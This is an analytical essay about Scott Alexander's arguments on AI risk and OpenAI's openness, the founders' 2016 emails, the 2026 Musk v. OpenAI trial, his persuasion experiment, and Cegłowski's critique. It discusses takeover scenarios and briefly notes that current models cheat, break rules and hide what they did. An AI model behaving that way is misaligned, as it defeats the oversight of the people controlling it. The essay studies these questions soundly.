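Alexander seems to have softened the argument after publishing it. The Future of Life Institute republished the post, and in its copy Alexander (2015) says that AI will become superhuman "very quickly, very dangerously". In the version now on the blog, he only asks what happens if progress is not slow and control is not easy. The copy is probably the earlier text, because the first commenter on the blog post quoted a sentence about Wells in wording that now appears only in the copy. The example of a hard takeoff also changed. In the copy, the cow-level AI has "solved P = NP", a famous problem in computer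 science, while in the current version it proves the Riemann hypothesis within a month.

The softer version is easier to defend, because someone who doubts that a hard takeoff will happen can still think it unwise to publish designs that would be fatal if it did. But that argument depends on the size of the risk, and Alexander gave no figure for it.

### Why he feared monopoly less

Openness also had the benefit of preventing one company or person from controlling AI. Alexander considered the ways this could happen and found none of them frightening enough to justify openness. If one company dominated the market, competitors might still overtake it, as Apple and Google overtook Microsoft when people expected Microsoft to take over the internet. In response to the worry about inequality, he argued that software costs almost nothing to copy. If a company became too powerful, the government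 could break it up or regulate it. To overpower the government, a company's AI would have to defeat the US military before anyone noticed. That would take a hard takeoff, and he thought nobody should share the research in that case.

The remaining possibility was that a company would build such an AI in secret. "So Google takes over the world? Fine," Alexander wrote. He would have preferred constitutional government, but he did not think a Google takeover was comparable to "human race likely destroyed".

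This is the weakest part of the post. He assumed what he needed to show when he wrote "likely", and a less terrible outcome can deserve more attention if it is much more probable. He also treated rule by Google as if it would resemble ordinary bad government. A ruler with a superintelligence might be impossible to remove, and so might the ruler's successors.

Musk also feared something close to the secret takeover. In a February 2016 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he told Greg Brockman, another founder, that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He objected to what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

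Alexander did guess correctly why people who had read Bostrom would do this. He had heard that competition between AI teams was growing, and he suspected that OpenAI was "an act of desperation", a risky way for Dr. Good to get ahead. Altman had first proposed the project to Musk in similar terms in May 2015, writing that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

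### What others made of the argument

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had helped launch a petition for transparency in AI, defended it against Alexander's post in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions had. Whoever won the race would already be using that power efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden further jump. An AI would also have to learn by interacting with the world, which takes time and is difficult to hide, so governments could find and stop a secret project if the public demanded it. Hibbard also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good if he worked in secret.

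Hibbard was right about the computing power. Only a few companies can afford to train the leading models, so Alexander's comparison with a bomb made from car parts fits building AI badly. It fits better once a company publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, because anyone can then download them and run the model with far less computing power than it took to train.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that "openness" covered too many things for a single verdict. He thought more openness would probably do good in the short term. Later on, sharing code, science and perhaps information about capabilities could make the race so close that any developer delayed by a safety method would lose. This is a more careful version of the contest between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. But Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and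 a project's goals was plausibly good in both the short and long run, and he wanted outsiders to be able to supervise a developer's plans. That would meet part of Hibbard's concern without giving Dr. Amoral the designs.

Viktoriya Krakovna, writing for the Future of Life Institute, tried to specify more exactly what was safe to share. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considered papers and data fairly safe, because it is hard to reconstruct a working system from them. She thought releasing all the code for a human-level AI before anyone had tested it would be "extremely unsafe". As a compromise, she suggested publishing the code that defines an AI's goals and withholding the code that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then check the goals without being able to build the AI. This would be hard to do with today's language models, because their goals, so far as they have any,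 are spread through the same weights as their abilities. Knowing what a developer rewarded in training also does not reveal exactly what the model learned.

In April 2017, Ben Hoffman, a blogger who knew people at OpenAI, used Alexander's post in a broader attack, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. Hoffman argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence. If it did, a second strong laboratory would put pressure on DeepMind, which might otherwise have used its lead to check its work. If it didn't, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from people working on the real problem. Commenters objected that DeepMind also published a great deal, and that its victories at Go had done more than OpenAI to start a race in Asia.

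One commenter also pointed out that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had both said they would not release dangerous work. Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity", and he had reason to, since Altman had told Levy that *anything* the group developed would be available to everyone. But Hoffman's main complaint did not depend on openness, because a laboratory can make its rivals hurry even if it publishes nothing.

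### The emails of 2 January 2016

Sixteen days after the post appeared, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, sent it to Musk, according to a court document reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Hassabis congratulated Musk on landing a rocket, then raised the interviews in which OpenAI's founders had been praising open source. He said open source was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the danger. He added that "this blog post" made some of the more obvious points well, and asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments.

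Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman six minutes later, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes after that. He took the post to argue that if takeoff is fast and building AI safely takes more work than building it carelessly, openness would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to its goal, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes".

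Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, 59 minutes after Hassabis had written. Nobody in the published exchange disputed Alexander's argument, though Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments.

Hassabis was not a neutral reader, because OpenAI existed largely to compete with his company. In the week of its launch, Altman had told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers". But a rival that published everything would have been useful to DeepMind, so it is not obvious that Hassabis was arguing from self-interest.

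### "Yup" goes to court

The exchange became public because Musk and OpenAI fell out. Musk left in 2018, and when he sued in 2024 he complained that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI replied by publishing some of his old emails, with Hassabis's name removed. OpenAI (2024) cited Musk's "Yup" as proof that he knew its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly what this literature calls human-level AI). The main text of OpenAI's post cut Sutskever's sentence off just before he said that sharing everything was right for the time being.

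The dispute reached a federal jury in Oakland in spring 2026. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt raised the exchange while cross-examining Musk on 30 April, according to live coverage by The Verge, reproduced in AIChief's *An "ongoing conversation" around open source*. When Savitt then asked whether Musk's own company, xAI, had made the advanced versions of its model Grok open source, Musk said, "No, but it will."

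Neither side had a consistent position on openness. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused the founders of failing to open-source their technology. But The Journal's *Musk, OpenAI lawyers begin closing arguments in landmark trial* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that the original purpose was safe AI that would be open-source "when applicable", which would have allowed OpenAI to withhold some of it. Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told OpenAI not to take "inconsistent positions" on whether its name had referred to open source, since it might have said something different in another case.

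On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide what the founders had promised. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* explains that the jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal.

### Did the post change OpenAI's policy?

Sutskever clearly read the post, because he summarized it accurately within the hour. But the idea of withholding some work was older. In June 2015, six months before Alexander wrote, Altman told Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all." In November Altman proposed requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman had therefore already sketched the "process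 for deciding which results not to share too quickly" that Alexander, at the end of his post, hoped OpenAI had.

Alexander was therefore attacking the founders' public statements, which promised more openness than they planned in private. Those statements soon became more cautious. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* that said giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later, and Musk approved it. Alexander's post may have encouraged this caution, but the founders could have reached it on their own.

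Commercial motives also played a part later. In an October 2022 email that Willison (2026) quoted, Altman proposed releasing a small model that people could run at home. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He was proposing openness as a way to hold back competitors, which is nearly the reverse of what he had told Levy.

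In February 2023 OpenAI said that its original thinking about openness had been wrong. Alexander was not much reassured, and in "OpenAI's 'Planning For AGI And Beyond'", published on Astral Codex Ten that March, he compared the company's safety promises to an oil company's pledge to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He now objected mainly to how fast OpenAI was advancing AI, and it could keep up that pace without publishing anything.

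### Open models so far

Other companies have since published the weights of capable models for anyone to download, which is much of what Alexander feared from OpenAI. No catastrophe like the one in the parable has followed. This is evidence against any general claim that publishing powerful AI is disastrous, but it doesn't test Alexander's claim, which was about systems that could overpower humanity, because nobody has published such a system.

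Progress has also been too gradual for a hard takeoff. Developers have had time to find faults and correct some of them, yet their models still cheat and break rules. This is closest to the case Alexander left out, where progress is slow enough for people to study the systems but control is hard. In that case, open weights help by letting outside researchers examine a model closely, but a developer who discovers a dangerous fault after release cannot recall the copies.

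## Did the posts change readers' minds?

Musk and Sutskever read one of Alexander's posts because a rival had sent it to them, but most people came to Slate Star Codex on their own. In September 2016, Alexander ran an experiment to find out whether essays on AI risk changed readers' minds. He was drafting the *Superintelligence FAQ*, and he explained in the post *AI Persuasion Experiment* that he wanted to see whether any of the many existing essays worked better than his before he promoted it. He was also curious whether persuasive essays work at all. He invited everyone to take part, "especially especially" people who thought AI risk was stupid.

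The last digit of each volunteer's birth date determined what they read:

| Last digit | Essay | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence" | Tim Urban, of the blog Wait But Why |
| 2 or 3 | A draft of the *Superintelligence FAQ* | Alexander |
| 4 or 5 | "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI" | Lyle Cantor |
| 6 or 7 | "Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" | Michael Cohen |
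| 8 or 9 | "Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation" | Sean Carroll, a physicist |

Carroll's essay was the control. It had nothing to do with AI risk, so if its readers became more worried, something other than the arguments must have caused it.

Alexander removed the authors' names and hosted all five essays on his own site. Only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written the essay they read, and 70% read to the end. His main question, chosen in advance, was "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", on a scale from 1 to 10. About half the volunteers answered it both before and after reading. The rest answered only afterwards, in case a first answer influenced the second.

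Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, which appeared that October, reports that concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. The four essays on AI did significantly better than the control, but the differences between them were not significant. When Alexander surveyed the volunteers again a month later, concern had dropped by about 0.2 points, and he estimated that two-thirds of the effect remained. He also asked how likely people thought five separate claims were, on the same scale:

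| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The claims readers doubted most were that AI would arrive soon and that it would then improve fast. Alexander found this encouraging, because the case for worrying doesn't strictly need either. The scores are not probabilities, though. A commenter called switchnode pointed out that the ends of the scale meant only "very unlikely" and "very likely", so a 1 might stand for anything from zero to 14%.

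Alexander recommended Urban's essay instead of his own FAQ. His reasons were that the FAQ's readers were somewhat underrepresented among the people whose concern had jumped by three points or more, Cantor's essay had lost much of its effect after a month, and some readers disliked Cohen's. He admitted that he might be "overinterpreting noise". Many commenters loved the FAQ, but Urban's and Cantor's essays had raised concern about as much. One commenter thought Urban's was easily the worst, with graphs that had no units, and several found Cantor's unbearably dry.

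### How much of the half-point came from the arguments?

Alexander's post doesn't make clear whether the 0.5 points includes the control group, or how far that group moved. Researchers usually measure persuasion by comparison with a control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had British adults talk about politics with a chatbot, then compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The equivalent here would be the gap between people who read about AI risk and people who read Carroll. If the 0.5 covers all five groups and the control group didn't move, the gap is just over 0.6 points. If the control group became more worried too, the gap could be much smaller.

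There is some evidence that even the control group, who read an essay by Carroll that wasn't about AI, became more worried about AI. A commenter called PedroS used the data to class 50.4% of Carroll's readers as "persuaded", compared with 62% to 64% of the readers of the other essays. PedroS didn't explain the method, so these figures are only a rough guide. But if they are right, about four-fifths of the people who became more worried after reading about AI would have done so after reading about something else.

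Some participants may have changed their answers because they felt they ought to. One, sconn, admitted feeling obliged to raise at least some scores, so as not to seem "unacceptably unswayed by argument". Another commenter, suntzuanime, had suspected this, since participants could easily tell a persuasive essay from a control. Alexander replied that many had not noticed, citing repeated complaints that Carroll's essay was irrelevant to AI risk, and that half the sample had no earlier score to raise. Suntzuanime answered that politeness would still make people more willing to agree with the essay in front of them, and wondered whether the result would hold for an experimenter "less beloved than you". That objection is sound, because participants with no earlier score could still want to please the experimenter.

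Another commenter, Salem, noticed that the effect was much the same whichever essay people read, and concluded that simply reading about AI risk had brought it to mind. Cantor's essay did nearly as well as the others, though by his own estimate it was only about a fifth as long. But the essays made much the same case, so we would also expect similar results if that case was persuasive. Alexander was surprised to find little evidence that essays focused on particular claims were any better at persuading people of those claims. Salem's explanation fits this finding better than persuasion does.

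The follow-up survey had problems too. A commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the second, and asked whether the loss of 1,280 people could explain the whole effect. Alexander replied that the rise had happened within the first survey, on a single day. That answers the objection to the half-point rise, but not to the claim that two-thirds of it lasted, because people who had found the subject interesting may have been more likely to come back. The follow-up form also initially had no option for birth dates ending in 8, which made up half the control group. Alexander conceded this in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* when a reader complained, and he fixed it, but some people with those birth dates may already have given up.

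The volunteers were also an odd audience for an introduction, since 60% already knew the debate at least fairly well and only about 2% had never heard of it. Alexander looked separately at the 38% who knew a little, and found that their concern had risen by 0.8 points. He thought this wasn't very different from the average rise of 0.5, given the smaller sample. But that average includes the 38%, so concern among the rest rose by only about 0.3. The essays may therefore have worked more than twice as well on the people they were meant for, although Alexander had too few complete beginners to test this properly.

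### Readers beyond the experiment

The experiment measured the effect of one essay on one day. Someone who followed Slate Star Codex for years might read hundreds of posts and come to trust the author, which could influence them more than any single argument.

Alexander improved the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's opinion of the rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong, more than his opinion of their argument about AI. In *Book Review*, which discusses the British journalist Tom Chivers's book about the rationalists, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), Aaronson gave "the rise of Scott Alexander" as one of four reasons he had moved closer to them. He admired Alexander's doubts, use of data and humour, and called him perhaps "the least culty cult leader in human history". But he took the prospect of human-level AI in his lifetime seriously because of progress in machine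 learning, and he still didn't know whether the danger was worth worrying about, even over 500 years. Chivers treats Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as decisive in making AI risk a mainstream concern, according to a reply under the review.

Effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with money and careers, has supplied much of the funding and many of the recruits for AI safety. Its regular survey has counted people who first heard of the movement through Slate Star Codex. But they may have found it through a post about charity or psychiatry, so the answers measure the influence of the whole blog rather than that of its posts on AI.

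Most of the evidence about the effect of the posts themselves comes from people who already agreed with them. The Future of Life Institute recommended Alexander's list of worried researchers as a "comprehensive review" and later republished his post on OpenAI. LessWrong hosts a copy of the FAQ, where newcomers can still find it. In his notes on the institute's January 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, Alexander called the event a successful attempt to make AI safety respectable. The organisers had put superintelligence on the same programme as unemployment and autonomous weapons, so researchers could attend without seeming to endorse the stranger topic. His invitation shows that Alexander, a psychiatrist, had gained access to the field within two years of his first main posts, but not that he had changed anyone's mind there.

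His later work reached a wider audience. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company that automates its own research and builds superintelligence. In one ending humanity dies, and in another developers slow down in time. His co-authors did most of the forecasting and credited him with rewriting their material in an engaging style. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, said in May that he had read it. A participant in the 2016 experiment had also responded more strongly to fiction, writing that the assigned essay left "very little impression" but that a short story someone recommended in the comments made a big one.

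### Should a persuasive argument make people suspicious?

A few days after Alexander published his results, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He posted the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). People still recommend it, as Boing Boing did this June in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

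Cegłowski compared believers in AI risk to visitors in robes who say that a UFO is coming in two years and whose case, after an hour, seems irrefutable. Judged on its merits, which he called the inside view, the case deserves belief. But judged by what kind of people the visitors are, regardless of what they say, which he called the outside view, everything about them suggests a cult. He wrote that believers in AI risk were often "freakishly smart" and could win any argument, but they also promised immortality, expected an all-powerful being, felt great urgency and needed money.

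Cegłowski took part of this argument from Alexander. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Alexander described reading cranks' alternative histories of the ancient world when he was young. Each one convinced him, and so did each rebuttal. Since the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he couldn't trust his own sense of being convinced on such subjects. Cegłowski asked why anyone should trust that sense on superintelligence.

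He also argued on the merits that a clever machine without a body might be helpless with people, just as Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not have talked his cat into a carrier. And he argued that programmers who couldn't build a secure webcam were unlikely to give a machine a perfect moral code on the first attempt.

Matthew Gray wrote the best reply, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He pointed out that a machine that needed to catch a cat could hire someone online, since an internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers and employ people. He agreed with Cegłowski about the webcam, and said this was why researchers should look for designs that don't have to be perfect the first time.

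Gray's main objection was that the outside view works equally well against strange ideas that are true. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. He accepted that appearances are some evidence, but said they should count for less once one has heard the arguments. He added that appearances weren't bad in this case, and listed ten respected researchers who took the problem seriously, five of whom had been on Alexander's list in 2015.

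This is a good answer for people who can judge the arguments, as an engineer in 1903 could have checked the Wright brothers' calculations. Cegłowski was talking about people who can't, and telling them to examine the arguments more closely just puts them back in the same position as during the hour with the visitors. But his advice has a similar weakness. His talk was also funny and persuasive, and listeners who couldn't trust their judgment of Bostrom's arguments had no better reason to trust their judgment of his.

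In Alexander's experiment, essays of very different quality had nearly the same effect, which is what Cegłowski would expect if something other than good reasoning was persuading readers. But the essays raised concern by only half a point out of ten, and a third of that increase disappeared within a month. That is too small an effect to support his description of superintelligence as an idea that "eats smart people."

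Evidence that doesn't depend on clever arguments would help someone who distrusts them. There was little in 2016, when Cegłowski could fairly call AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Researchers can now test whether AI models cheat, disobey instructions or hide what they have done, and sceptics can look at the results for themselves. These tests give some evidence about whether developers can control their machines, but they can't yet settle whether a superintelligence would overpower humanity. On that question, people still have to decide how far to trust an argument.
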